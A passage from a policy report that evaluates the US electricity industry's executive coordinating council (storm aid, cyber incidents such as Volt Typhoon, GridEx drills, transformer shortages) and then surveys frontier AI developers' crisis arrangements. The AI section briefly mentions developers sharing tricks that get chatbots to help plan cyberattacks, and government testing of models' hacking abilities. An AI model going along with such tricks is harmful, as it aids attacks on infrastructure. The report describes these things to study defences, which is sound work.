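Critics blamed CenterPoint's preparation. Trees it had not trimmed fell on its lines. Its public outage map had been offline since a storm in May, so customers could not find out when to expect power. It had spent about $800 million leasing large mobile generators that were poorly suited to such a storm. Governor Greg Abbott faulted the company for not having enough workers in place beforehand. CenterPoint apologized and promised to trim more trees, replace weak poles and communicate better.

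CenterPoint was solvent, on the mainland and used to working with outside crews, so it had none of PREPA's excuses. Mutual assistance brought in people and trucks, but the outcome was still poor. The council has no control over the host utility's decisions about when to ask for help, where crews should wait and what they should do first. It also has no control over the utility's past spending on trees and poles, which helps determine how much the crews have to fix.

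### The emergencies this system suits

Storm assistance works best when a disaster gives some warning and hits one region hard while leaving others intact. It also helps if the damage is visible and the work is familiar enough that a visiting crew can start on its first day. Mainland hurricanes fit this description well, but the disaster in Puerto Rico fit it poorly, partly because some of the island's grid used equipment that wasn't standard on the mainland and had to be specially ordered by utilities.

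The damaged utility also has to be able to ask for help, house the crews and tell them where to go. An industry that relies on this system needs a plan for a member that can do none of these things, because that member may need help the most. The Puerto Rico effort eventually produced such a plan, in which the helpers brought their own management and supplies. That plan came in January and would have helped far more in September, just after the hurricane.

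The council is most useful in a fairly narrow set of cases, when crews and equipment are ready but need a federal decision, such as lifting a flight restriction, before they can proceed. It is less useful when generating capacity is short or when a utility has neglected its lines for years.

A disaster that hit most of the country at once would be even harder to handle, because utilities would need their crews at home. The 2017 season caused shortages on a smaller scale. After three hurricanes in a month, the mainland still had enough line workers to lend, but transformers, poles and wire ran low, and GAO found that some materials were available only as fast as factories could make them.

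## How has the council performed against cyber threats?

According to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), no cyberattack had cut off electricity in North America by December 2025. Ball runs the E-ISAC, the industry's center for sharing threat information. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) therefore has no record of restoring power after a cyberattack, though it has one for hurricanes. The public evidence consists of warnings, precautions and exercises, and the E-ISAC and federal agencies are more visible than the council in most of it.

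The lack of blackouts does not prove that the defenses work. Some intruders want access that they can use later, and until they use it, a successful intrusion may cause no more outages than a failed one. Ball's statement also leaves out any damage other than lost power. It therefore does not count the 2021 attack on Delta-Montrose, the Colorado cooperative, which needed about four months to recover even though its customers never lost power.

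### Ukraine's blackout

In December 2015, hackers cut power to up to 250,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. Utility Dive describes this as the first successful cyberattack on a power grid, with Russian hackers the main suspects. The attackers took over operators' computers at local power companies and opened circuit breakers remotely. Ukrainian crews restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

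In March 2016 the E-ISAC and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, published a technical analysis of the attack. By mid-2017 the council had responded by starting the Cyber Mutual Assistance program and urging utilities to prepare to run a damaged grid. The Ukrainian repair shows why this preparation matters, since a utility that no longer had staff able to operate its substations by hand could have been without power for much longer.

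In December 2016, hackers tripped every breaker at a transmission substation north of Kyiv. Shortly afterward, according to BloombergQuint's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*, Russian malware turned up inside as many as 10 US utilities, including the operator of a nuclear plant in Kansas. The council's new precautions had not kept the malware out, but they were mainly meant to limit the damage from an attack.

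### SolarWinds

In December 2020, security researchers discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds, software that many large organizations use to manage their networks. Federal officials ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software, and NERC sent utilities a security alert. Ball explained that NERC can use some alerts to require utilities to report their progress in protecting themselves.

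CyberScoop reported the following April that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities that shared data with NERC had installed the tainted software. The spies followed up on only a small share of the organizations they could have entered, so they may have gone no further at these utilities.

The council issued a public statement, but it is unclear what else it did in the first weeks. Results were easier to measure in 2021. In April, the Biden administration began a 100-day effort to get utilities to monitor their control systems for intruders. By late July, according to the White House, at least 150 utilities with almost 90 million residential customers had installed monitoring technology or agreed to do so, though the figure does not separate the two groups. The council probably helped, because it gave officials a ready channel to the executives who could approve the spending.

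### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented success against a cyber threat involved Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group active since mid-2021. Its hackers often work through poorly protected routers in homes and small offices. Once inside a victim's network, they mostly use legitimate tools already there, which leaves little malware for defenders to find. According to Ball, they aim more to keep access they could later use for disruption than to steal data right away.

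The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) began reporting on Volt Typhoon to the Department of Energy and participating utilities in October 2022, about seven months before Microsoft and the federal cyber agency CISA publicly disclosed the group's activity in May 2023. Utilities in the program put sensors on their networks, and the department's national laboratories help analyze the data using government intelligence.

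Ball had a reason to present CRISP well, because he was asking Congress for money to expand it, but he gave specific dates. The council can take only indirect credit, because the E-ISAC manages the program in partnership with the department. Aaronson, the Edison Electric Institute executive, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that CRISP was one result of industry and government working together through bodies like the council. Companies using CRISP then served more than 75 percent of US customers. In December 2025, Ball put the figure at more than 90 percent.

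The early reports did not protect everyone. In November 2023 the FBI called the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, to warn that Volt Typhoon was in its network. Dragos, a security company that worked with the utility, later reported that the hackers had been there for more than 300 days. They had collected information about the utility's operating procedures and grid layout, but customers did not lose power.

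Those dates mean the hackers got in around the beginning of 2023, after CRISP's first reports but before the public warning. It is unclear whether Littleton had seen the early reports. The E-ISAC shares some of CRISP's findings with utilities outside the program, but a small utility may have nobody with the time to read them and search its network for an intruder who leaves few traces. The Department of Energy helps some smaller utilities join CRISP, though Ball put past funding for this at only about $3 million a year.

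The government also did things that no utility could. The FBI got a court's permission to delete Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of American routers. Most of the owners didn't know that hackers were using their routers.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Hackers began using AI agents much more in the fall of 2026. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

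It is too early to judge how well the electricity industry has coped. A call among chief executives may help less in these attacks than in a hurricane, because an attacker could exploit a flaw at many utilities before the call takes place. The E-ISAC is better suited because it can hold an industry-wide broadcast call within hours of a major event. Utilities' staff must then install the fix, which will probably take longer at small utilities.

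### How GridEx works

GridEx is the industry's main rehearsal for a large attack. The E-ISAC has held it every two years since 2011. For two days, utilities and other organizations practice their emergency plans from their own offices while organizers feed them news of simulated cyber and physical attacks. Senior executives and officials then meet in a separate, invitation-only session to discuss the decisions they would face in such a crisis.

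The scenarios are deliberately extreme. In the November 2021 exercise, participants had to work out how to restore power without cell phones or other telecommunications, during a wave of cyberattacks and disinformation. Russia invaded Ukraine three months later, and README's *Dire grid hacking scenario sparked “shields up” approach to Russian threat* linked the exercise to American utilities' high alert after the invasion. The exercise may well have helped executives take the threat seriously, but the invasion alone was a strong reason to do so.

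The next exercise, GridEx VII in November 2023, had more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organizations, including natural gas and telecommunications companies. Aaronson described it as a test of the measures needed to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, and as practice in giving the public a consistent message.

GridEx VIII followed on November 18 and 19, 2025, with the executive session on November 20. It simulated a coordinated attack by a foreign state. According to the American Public Power Association, more than 370 organizations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023. Participants included the association's chief executive, who also sits on the council's executive committee, and the heads of Seattle City Light and Nebraska Public Power District.

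Much of the growth came from small and medium-sized utilities, whose participation rose by 70 percent. NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* reported that the number of participating cooperatives rose from 35 to 77. The E-ISAC had made the exercise easier to join by offering a ready-made slide deck for a discussion and a smaller version of the drill called GridEx-in-a-Box. GridEx-in-a-Box has two short scenarios, one cyber and one physical, and utilities can leave out events that do not fit their systems.

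Utilities also have a regulatory reason to take part. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham (2025), the security chief at Basin Electric, a large North Dakota cooperative, explained that the exercise can count toward the incident response plan tests that NERC's mandatory standards require. One standard requires a test at least every 15 months, so a utility that relied on GridEx alone would miss the deadline. It can use the boxed version in the years between.

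Turnout had only partly recovered by 2025 and was still below the 526 organizations that NERC counted in 2019, before the pandemic.

### What happened to the recommendations

After each exercise, NERC publishes a report with recommendations. The executives from GridEx VII met again in late March 2024 and agreed with the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began work on an action plan. The table shows the main recommendations from the last two exercises and what is publicly known about the results.

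| Exercise | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bring in more small utilities and Canadian organizations | Done in 2025 |
| 2023 | Keep voice and data communications working in a crisis | Partly done; the E-ISAC and others reviewed the council's emergency procedures and developed new tools |
| 2023 | Improve coordination between governments and industry in a large crisis | Executives agreed to it in March 2024; the effect is unclear |
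| 2023 | Prepare for long disruptions to energy markets | Unclear |
| 2025 | Improve communication between the council and reliability coordinators | Next GridEx is in 2027 |
| 2025 | Work out with the military how much power its critical sites need | Next GridEx is in 2027 |
| 2025 | Identify lawful technology for dealing with drones | Next GridEx is in 2027 |

The recommendation about the exercise itself was the easiest to carry out, because the E-ISAC could act on it alone. Improving communications has been harder. The council was testing backup technologies in 2019, the 2021 scenario included a loss of telecommunications, and communications came up again in the 2023 report. The E-ISAC then worked with the council's secretariat and others on an in-depth review of the procedures and tools the council would use in an emergency. Ball told Congress that the review had produced practical recommendations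 and tools, but he did not describe them.

The report on the 2025 exercise, GridEx VIII, recommended that the council and reliability coordinators improve their communication so that they could keep working together in a large-scale emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. Reliability coordinators are the control centers that oversee the high-voltage grid across whole regions, and they can order utilities to act to keep it stable.

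Many reliability coordinators are regional grid operators, which lost their reserved seat in the council's leadership under its 2023 charter. The charter may not have caused the problem, since the operators can still advise the council. But executives deciding which repairs come first need to know what the grid can safely handle, and reliability coordinators are the best source of that information.

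The drone recommendation quickly became more urgent. NERC published its report in early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which has used drones against American forces. Utility Dive noted that the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly urged energy companies to increase their security. NERC asks federal agencies to help the industry find "legally accessible technology" and to clarify what support the government can give, so utilities apparently did not know what they were allowed to do about a drone over a substation.

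GridEx is good at exposing gaps like these before a real attack does. It is weaker evidence of how the council would perform in a real one, because participants know the date months in advance, no utility puts its own customers at risk by sharing staff or equipment, and the E-ISAC both designs the exercise and reviews the results.

### The Energy Threat Analysis Center

Utilities and the government often each have information about a threat that the other lacks. An intelligence analyst may learn that foreign hackers are studying a certain type of controller without knowing what it does on the grid, while a utility engineer who knows what it does may be unaware of the hackers' interest. The Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) puts such people in regular contact.

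The Department of Energy leads the center through CESER, its energy security office. Industry partners, including the E-ISAC, meet government analysts in classified and unclassified settings. The national laboratories contribute technical analysis. Ball said the partners had worked together on threats from Russia's war in Ukraine, supply chain problems, and weaknesses in the technology that runs physical equipment.

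The center does a different job from the E-ISAC, which serves more than 1,900 member and partner organizations and has to send out information that all of them can use. The center has only seventeen utility partners, so they can discuss secrets and unconfirmed suspicions more freely. Other utilities depend on the center to turn what it learns into warnings that people without security clearances can read.

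Industry and government both want to keep the center, which began as a pilot. In April 2024, Aaronson asked senators to put it into law, and Ball made the same request to the House in December 2025. A month later, the department told the House that a draft bill on the center would strengthen energy security, and offered to work on the details (Fitzsimmons, 2026, *Testimony of Alex Fitzsimmons*). A permanent legal basis would make it easier for utilities to commit analysts for years at a time.

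All three witnesses described what the center does, but none named an attack it had detected or stopped. Secrecy may explain this, since publicizing a success could show attackers how analysts had found them. The center's growth from four partners is some evidence of its value, because utilities are unlikely to keep sending skilled people to meetings they find useless. CRISP has a stronger public record because of its early reports on Volt Typhoon.

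### What federal auditors found

In 2017 GAO, the audit agency that reviewed the Puerto Rico recovery, counted 27 federal efforts since 2013 to make the grid more resilient. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ran them. GAO judged the efforts fragmented and partly overlapping but found no outright duplication.

Aaronson pointed out that hydroelectric dams involve three federal agencies: the Department of Energy for electricity, the Environmental Protection Agency for water and CISA for dams. To restart a grid that has failed completely, operators need plants that can start without outside electricity, and about 40 percent of those are hydroelectric. If hackers attacked several dams at once, the owners might have to deal with all three agencies while trying to bring back the power.

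In 2019 GAO found that the Department of Energy had not fully analyzed the risks of cyberattacks on the grid, and that the energy regulator had decided which facilities must meet the mandatory cybersecurity standards without considering a coordinated attack on many sites in different places. Both agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations.

GAO's 2021 report examined distribution systems, the local lines and substations that carry power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. These systems were becoming more vulnerable, partly because utilities increasingly operated them remotely. NERC's mandatory standards mostly cover the high-voltage grid, while states are mainly responsible for regulating distribution. The Department of Energy's plans did not fully address the risks to distribution, and officials said this was because they had prioritized power plants and transmission lines.

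That priority was understandable, because the loss of a major transmission line can affect several states and an attack on one local system usually cannot. But in Ukraine in 2015, hackers attacked local distribution companies, and Littleton is one too. GAO noted that nobody understood well how large the effects of an attack on distribution systems could be. It recommended that the department address these risks more fully in its plans, in coordination with Homeland Security, the states and industry, and the department agreed.

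The department has since done more for local utilities. By April 2024 it was working with state regulators on basic cybersecurity standards for distribution systems and for smaller power sources such as rooftop solar panels. The standards are voluntary unless a state adopts them, so a utility's obligations could still depend on its state.

Fitzsimmons, who runs CESER, said that a program for rural and municipal utilities had helped more than 500 of them with security technology, skills and policies by January 2026. That is roughly one in six of the about 3,000 public power and cooperative utilities. Fitzsimmons acknowledged that many of these utilities struggle to defend themselves against foreign states because they lack money or staff.

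All 56 states and territories have completed energy security plans, which must consider cyber and physical attacks. A bill before the House in January 2026 would require the plans to cover threats to local facilities and the risks of letting equipment vendors do maintenance. Another bill would put an assistant secretary in charge of the Energy Department's emergency work and aim to improve the department's coordination with other agencies.

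These measures deal with many of the weaknesses that GAO described, but most of them depend on Congress, the states or the department's budget.

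## Does it matter that chief executives take part?

Chief executives probably help when an emergency needs quick decisions from several utilities and a senior official at the same time, but nobody seems to have measured how much. In two efforts with especially visible results, the council produced a practical guide to the COVID-19 pandemic within days and documented a transformer shortage in 2022. It was still describing a "supply chain crisis" in April 2026.

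### What executives bring

Chief executives can commit money and people. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council wrote in March 2015 that chief executives approve strategy, set priorities and decide on investments, then leave their staff to work out the details. If a utility needs to check thousands of computers overnight, its chief executive can assign staff that its security manager may have to ask for.

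The panel's example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. The panel reported that after chief executives met to share information about the flaw, the industry acted quickly and effectively. The panel gave no figures, and companies in every other industry were also rushing to fix Heartbleed.

A chief executive can lend staff immediately but may need approval from a board or a state commission to buy expensive equipment. According to GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a large power transformer can cost as much as $10 million, and some utilities feared that regulators would not let them charge customers for a spare.

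Executives can also hold or obtain security clearances. Security managers can too, and they have more time for briefings, but a manager who hears about a threat in a classified briefing cannot tell an uncleared boss why the company should spend money to counter it. An executive who attends the briefing can act on the threat directly.

The rank of industry's representatives also affects whom the government sends. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that agencies sent their most capable people to work with chief executives. The executives were skeptical of such meetings unless secretaries or deputy secretaries kept attending. An administration official told the panel that requests from the field during disasters like Superstorm Sandy could be conflicting and confusing, and that chief executives "cut to the heart" of the issue. Chief executives can also agree on a public message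 during the call, because they rarely need anyone else in the company to approve it.

Exercises can show executives problems they might overlook in a written report. In the executive session of GridEx II in November 2013, 31 senior people from industry and government worked through a severe attack on the grid. They learned that some of their assumptions about the response were wrong, and that losing large transformers would cause long outages because the industry had no warehouses of spares. Work on the council's emergency playbook followed. The advisory panel had already warned in 2010 about the lack of spares, so the exercise mainly made a known problem harder to ignore.

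Agreement among executives does not guarantee quick action. The panel found that both industry and government had too few people to follow up on what their leaders had agreed, and it wanted a permanent federal budget for such staff. The council made information sharing one of its first objectives in 2013. At a 2019 conference, Connie Lau, the chief executive of Hawaiian Electric Industries, said the council was still at an early stage of arranging agreements to improve it, according to Daily Energy Insider.

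### The pandemic guide

The council's COVID-19 team worked quickly. The first edition of its guide, *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, 2020), was current as of March 10, 2020. That edition was five pages long, mostly checklists of things for utilities to consider, such as how many employees could log in from home at once, when to turn visitors away, and whether critical sites had food and medical supplies for staff who might have to live there.

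There were at least eleven versions, although the council counts ten. The eleventh, *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, is dated July 7, 2021, and is about 125 pages long. It includes advice on lending control room operators to other utilities and on entering the homes of infected customers. Control rooms were a particular worry because few people at a utility are qualified to run them, and those people normally work close together.

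A team that formed in a hurry produced a useful guide, but it is less clear how much the chief executives contributed. The 2021 edition lists the members of nine specialist groups, on subjects such as power plants, supplies and medical issues, and none of the six executives who signed the introduction is among them. The members came from utilities, trade associations and federal agencies. A committee of operations managers might have written much the same guide without a council of chief executives.

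The executives probably contributed most by releasing these people from their usual work and taking problems to the government. The council held calls with senior officials twice a week, according to Daily Energy Insider's *ESCC crucial link between government, electric power industry during COVID-19 crisis*. The Department of Homeland Security designated utility employees as essential workers, which strengthened their claim to scarce protective equipment, tests and vaccines. The council's leaders later listed this designation among the industry's successes.

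Only the government could make that designation, so this is the kind of problem the council is supposed to solve. But the department's guidance also covered workers in other critical industries, including some whose councils had no chief executives, so utility workers would probably have been on the list anyway.

The power stayed on during the pandemic, but utilities already had their own continuity plans. The guide was optional, and the council does not appear to have published how many utilities followed it.

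### The transformer shortage

The supply-chain team worked on a shortage of distribution transformers that utilities could not solve on their own. These transformers, the metal cans on utility poles and the boxes on the ground near buildings, lower the voltage of electricity before it reaches customers. Utilities need them to replace old equipment, connect new homes and rebuild after storms. When orders surged after the first year of the pandemic, factories could not keep up.

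Buddy Hasten, the chief executive of Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corporation, chaired the team. In NRECA's *Hasten Utility Supply Crunch Is a Demand Side Problem*, he described a manufacturer that had raised production by 85 percent since 2016 and still could not meet demand. The team found that average waits for distribution transformers rose 443 percent between 2020 and 2022. Orders that once took two to four months were taking more than a year on average.

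The team then sent recommendations to the Department of Energy, and the trade associations made their own requests to Congress and the department. The table shows what followed.

| Request | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Relieve the labor shortage in transformer factories | Team | The department still had no plan with goals and dates in August 2023 |
| Provide loan guarantees and other financing for factories | Team | Three manufacturers disclosed about $41 million in tax credits for transformer projects |
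| Expand US production of the special steel in transformer cores | Team | One US company still supplied about 95 percent of the steel for US-made cores |
| Plan electrification programs around the equipment available | Team | Unclear |
| Appropriate $1 billion under the Defense Production Act | Associations | No sign that money under the act reached transformer makers |
| Drop or soften a proposed efficiency rule | Associations | The department adopted a weaker rule in April 2024 |

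Much of this comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). In August 2022 Congress had provided $500 million for use under the Defense Production Act, but half went to heat pumps and the rest to the Defense Department. The tax credits were part of a $10 billion program for many kinds of energy projects. Congress expanded that program three months before the associations cited the team's findings in their request for money, so the team deserves little credit for the expansion.

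The efficiency rule is the clearest success for the industry. The first version, from January 2023, might have forced manufacturers to switch to another type of steel during a shortage. Forty-seven senators objected, and the American Public Power Association (2024) acknowledged campaigning against the rule with other industries. The final version required smaller improvements and gave manufacturers five years to comply instead of three. The team's data may have strengthened the argument, but the change seems to have resulted from ordinary lobbying.

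The shortage did ease. The wait for a distribution transformer fell from about two years in 2024 to 30 weeks by the second quarter of 2025, according to a consultancy's estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. That was still at least roughly twice as long as before the shortage. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* forecast that US supply in 2025 would fall 10 percent short of demand for distribution transformers and 30 percent short for the larger power transformers. A 50 percent federal tariff on imported steel, which has applied to transformer cores since August 2025, may also have made the team's work harder.

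The record is worse for the largest transformers. They took 18 to 24 months to make in 2010, and more recently an official in the Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* put the wait at three to four years. The official credited the supply-chain team with working to strengthen US manufacturing but named no factory or order that resulted.

The team did well at what executives could do themselves. It collected figures from all three ownership classes, showed that the shortage was national and brought this finding to senior officials. But agreement among utility chief executives could not substitute for transformer production or federal appropriations, which they do not control. GAO found that the Department of Energy was using the team to stay informed but had no plan for acting on what it learned. The department partly agreed with GAO's recommendation to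 make one.

### Other explanations for the industry's record

The networks that send crews after storms are much older than the council, so its chief executives cannot take credit for the crews. They have a stronger claim to credit for the federal help with roads and airspace, but executives and cabinet secretaries were already in touch during Hurricane Sandy, before the council existed. This suggests that high-level contact is useful, but it is weak evidence that the contact requires a formal council with a charter and 27 seats.

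Mandatory rules may explain more of the industry's readiness than voluntary meetings do. Utilities must meet NERC's reliability standards whatever their chief executives' priorities. Private contracts can also bind utilities. Members of the Edison Electric Institute's Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which is older than the chief executives' council, must keep a set number of transformers and share them if a terrorist attack leads the president to declare an emergency.

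Still, the rules do not cover every substation or every decision in a crisis. In December 2022, attackers damaged two North Carolina substations and cut power to about 45,000 customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission asked NERC whether its physical security standard should cover more sites, and in April 2023 NERC advised against expanding it. Protection at substations outside the standard depends largely on how much each utility chooses to spend, and its executives have a large say in that. Standards for utilities also do not cover government decisions, such as when a cabinet department should open a road.

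Another reason for doubt is that much of the praise comes from insiders. Only one of the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's 19 interviews for its 2015 report was with the chief executive of an electric company, and that was Lau, a member of the panel herself. Adrienne Lotto, a senior vice president of the American Public Power Association, later served on the panel's transformer subcommittee, according to the association's *National Council Publishes Report on Addressing Power Transformer Shortage*. By April 2026 she was also part of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's secretariat.

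Insiders know the industry and are sometimes critical of it. For example, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) described the shortage as a serious and unsolved national security risk two years after the supply-chain team began its work. GAO is more independent, but its audits examine federal agencies, so they provide little evidence of what the executives added.

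### Lobbying and representation

The council's charter describes it as "non-advocacy", but in practice its work can be close to advocacy. A Department of Energy web page from December 2020 described the council as supporting "policy- and public affairs-related activities". The advisory panel considered it a benefit that the council could quickly gather expertise for the industry to use when speaking to Congress.

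The transformer effort shows how one activity leads to the other. On November 18, 2022, NRECA, the American Public Power Association, the Edison Electric Institute and three builders' groups (2022) wrote to congressional appropriators to ask for the $1 billion, using the team's findings as their main evidence. The heads of the three utility associations signed the letter, and all three had earlier signed the pandemic guide as members of the council's executive committee.

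This can reasonably be defended, because the associations signed in their own names, the letter was open about its purpose, and the shortage was real. Utilities and manufacturers told GAO in interviews about long waits and steep price increases. Officials would want to know about such a shortage even if the people reporting it hoped for money. But a team whose sponsors plan to ask for money has a reason to collect facts that support the request, so officials should have someone else check the figures.

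Critics of the industry are particularly concerned about the influence of investor-owned companies. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Utility Trade Association Tracker* (2026) records which of these companies fund and help lead the associations that influence Congress and federal agencies. The associations have a larger role in the council, where they choose most of the members and supply the staff.

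The advisory panel defended the associations' involvement by arguing that small and medium-sized companies often cannot spare people for regular meetings, so an association has to speak for them. This is a fair point, and small utilities' problems did reach the supply-chain team, which was led by an electric cooperative executive. One utility told GAO that a small distribution transformer quoted at about $5,700 in 2020 would cost at least $22,000 in February 2023.

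However, representation has not given small utilities equal access to help. None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that GAO interviewed took part in the industry's main programs for sharing spare transformers. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the programs.

Customers have no seats on the council. Customers of cooperatives and many city utilities can at least vote for the people who oversee the utility, but customers of investor-owned companies have to rely on regulators. The dispute over transformer efficiency shows why their absence matters. Customers usually pay for the power that transformers waste, and more efficient ones waste less, but nobody on the council had the job of arguing the customers' side. The American Public Power Association argued that the savings from the efficiency rule would be minimal and that the rule would worsen the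 shortage, and it may have been right.

Closed meetings make all these concerns harder to assess. Executives have good reasons to discuss weak points in the grid privately, but those reasons do not apply to everything on the agenda. Just Security's *Convening Before the Crisis*, which argues for a new national security forum of business leaders and officials, proposes public sessions alongside closed ones. The forum would publish a yearly assessment of where coordination was failing, and the government would have to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The electricity council could do something similar without revealing secrets.

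### The Colonial Pipeline comparison

The oil and gas industry offers a rough comparison. In May 2021, after a ransomware attack, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the East Coast's fuel. Oil and gas companies already had their own coordinating council and the same federal partner as electric utilities, the Department of Energy. Even so, according to Just Security, officials held government-only meetings and phoned executives they already knew.

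The comparison does not show that a council of chief executives would have handled the shutdown better. It involves one incident, and the description of the response as improvised comes from an article that argued for a new forum. It is also unclear what the oil and gas council did that week or how senior its members were.

The two industries also need different kinds of help. After a hurricane, a utility needs other companies' crews. Colonial had to decide when its own pipeline was safe to restart, and no other chief executive could lend it a replacement pipeline. A stronger council might have helped with public communication, since panic buying emptied many gas stations, but it might have done little to shorten the shutdown.

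The shutdown shows that officials may not use a council even when they have one, and that they can reach executives without it. Just Security notes that recent administrations have regularly called chief executives directly, but that such calls favor people who already have connections. This may be the best argument for a standing council, because the head of Duke Energy can probably reach a cabinet secretary without one, but the manager of a small-town utility needs an association with a place on the call.

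Comparing all 16 critical sectors would be more informative than looking at one pipeline. Most sector councils had no chief executives in 2015, so electricity could be compared with many others. But electricity also differs from most of them in its local monopolies, mandatory standards and long practice of mutual aid, any of which could explain a faster recovery.

### What would count as better evidence

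The council could keep a public log of when a utility made each request for help, when the request reached the executives and when an agency acted. Researchers could then compare these requests with similar ones that went through state emergency offices or an association's transport staff. The comparison would have to account for difficulty, because executives probably get the hardest cases.

Exercises would allow a fairer test. The E-ISAC could give the same scenario to several groups and decide at random which groups have chief executives and which have deputies with written authority to commit staff and money. If the deputies decided as well and as quickly as the chief executives, authority would matter more than title. A real crisis could still differ, since a cabinet secretary might return a chief executive's call sooner than a deputy's.

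Researchers could also use the end of CIPAC to check whether the industries that stopped discussing sensitive subjects with the government became slower than electric utilities to share warnings or fix known flaws. They would need to allow for cuts to federal cybersecurity staff, which affected some sectors more than others.

The council could also publish its unclassified action items, with deadlines and the names of those who must act. Readers could then separate the tasks that utilities can finish themselves from those that depend on Congress or a manufacturer. It would be unfair to blame the executives for money that Congress never provided, but they should be able to show that they did what they promised to do themselves.

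## What crisis coordination do frontier AI developers have now?

As of December 2026, frontier AI developers have several ways to share threat information, let the government test their models and get software flaws fixed. Almost all of these arrangements are voluntary and built for routine work. None of the main arrangements brings the developers' chief executives together with senior officials to handle an emergency, as the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) does for utilities.

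| Arrangement | Who takes part | Rank | Voluntary? | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading US developers | Unclear, probably specialists | Yes | Routine exchange |
| Anthropic's Mythos coalition | Companies Anthropic chose | Unclear | Yes | Fixing flaws before attackers find them |
| Commerce Department testing | Developers and federal evaluators | Probably technical staff | Yes | Checks before release |
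| Testing under the June 2026 order | Developers, the National Security Agency and others | "Senior representatives" at the August briefing | Officially yes | Checks before release |
| Gold Eagle | Developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies | Cabinet secretaries announced it; analysts handle the reports | Yes | Sorting and fixing software flaws |
| AI information-sharing center | AI companies and federal agencies | Undecided | Probably | Routine warnings; still in planning when an official last described it |
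| State reporting laws | Large developers and state governments | No particular rank | No | Reports after an incident |

### What the companies run themselves

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body for safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. For example, if one company discovers a trick that gets its chatbot to help plan a cyberattack, it can warn the others, because the same trick may work on their chatbots.

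The forum's exchange resembles the E-ISAC's work for utilities, but serves a handful of companies. Specialists can run it without involving their chief executives. Passing on a warning also commits a company to very little, since it does not oblige anyone to withdraw a model or lend staff to a rival.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, too dangerous to release. It instead gave access to a coalition of critical infrastructure companies, which used the model to strengthen other companies' defenses. According to Just Security, Anthropic chose the members and funded the work, and the government had no formal role. Cybersecurity Dive reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that large banks were among the first users. According to *The Invisible Backbone*,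 a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the model found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic had security contractors check each report.

This may be the best example so far of a developer organizing a defense against a danger that its own technology had made worse. Anthropic could start quickly because it did not need anyone's agreement, but it also decided who got protection first. Any utility can join the ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance program, while a company that Anthropic left out had to wait for others to find and fix its flaws. Just Security warned that companies might also use such coalitions to shut out competitors.

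More groups have followed. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threat intelligence (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard each started projects to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hoped the groups would work together but expected anyone who found a flaw to need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

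### Testing models before release

The developers' longest-running arrangement with the government is through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more developers signed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed over 40 pre-release model evaluations. The White House was still pressing Meta to join in late June, when the company said it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

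President Trump added a second testing system on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints in full. It works in three steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
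- The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order states that its section on testing does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models, so a company can decline to take part, at least formally. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

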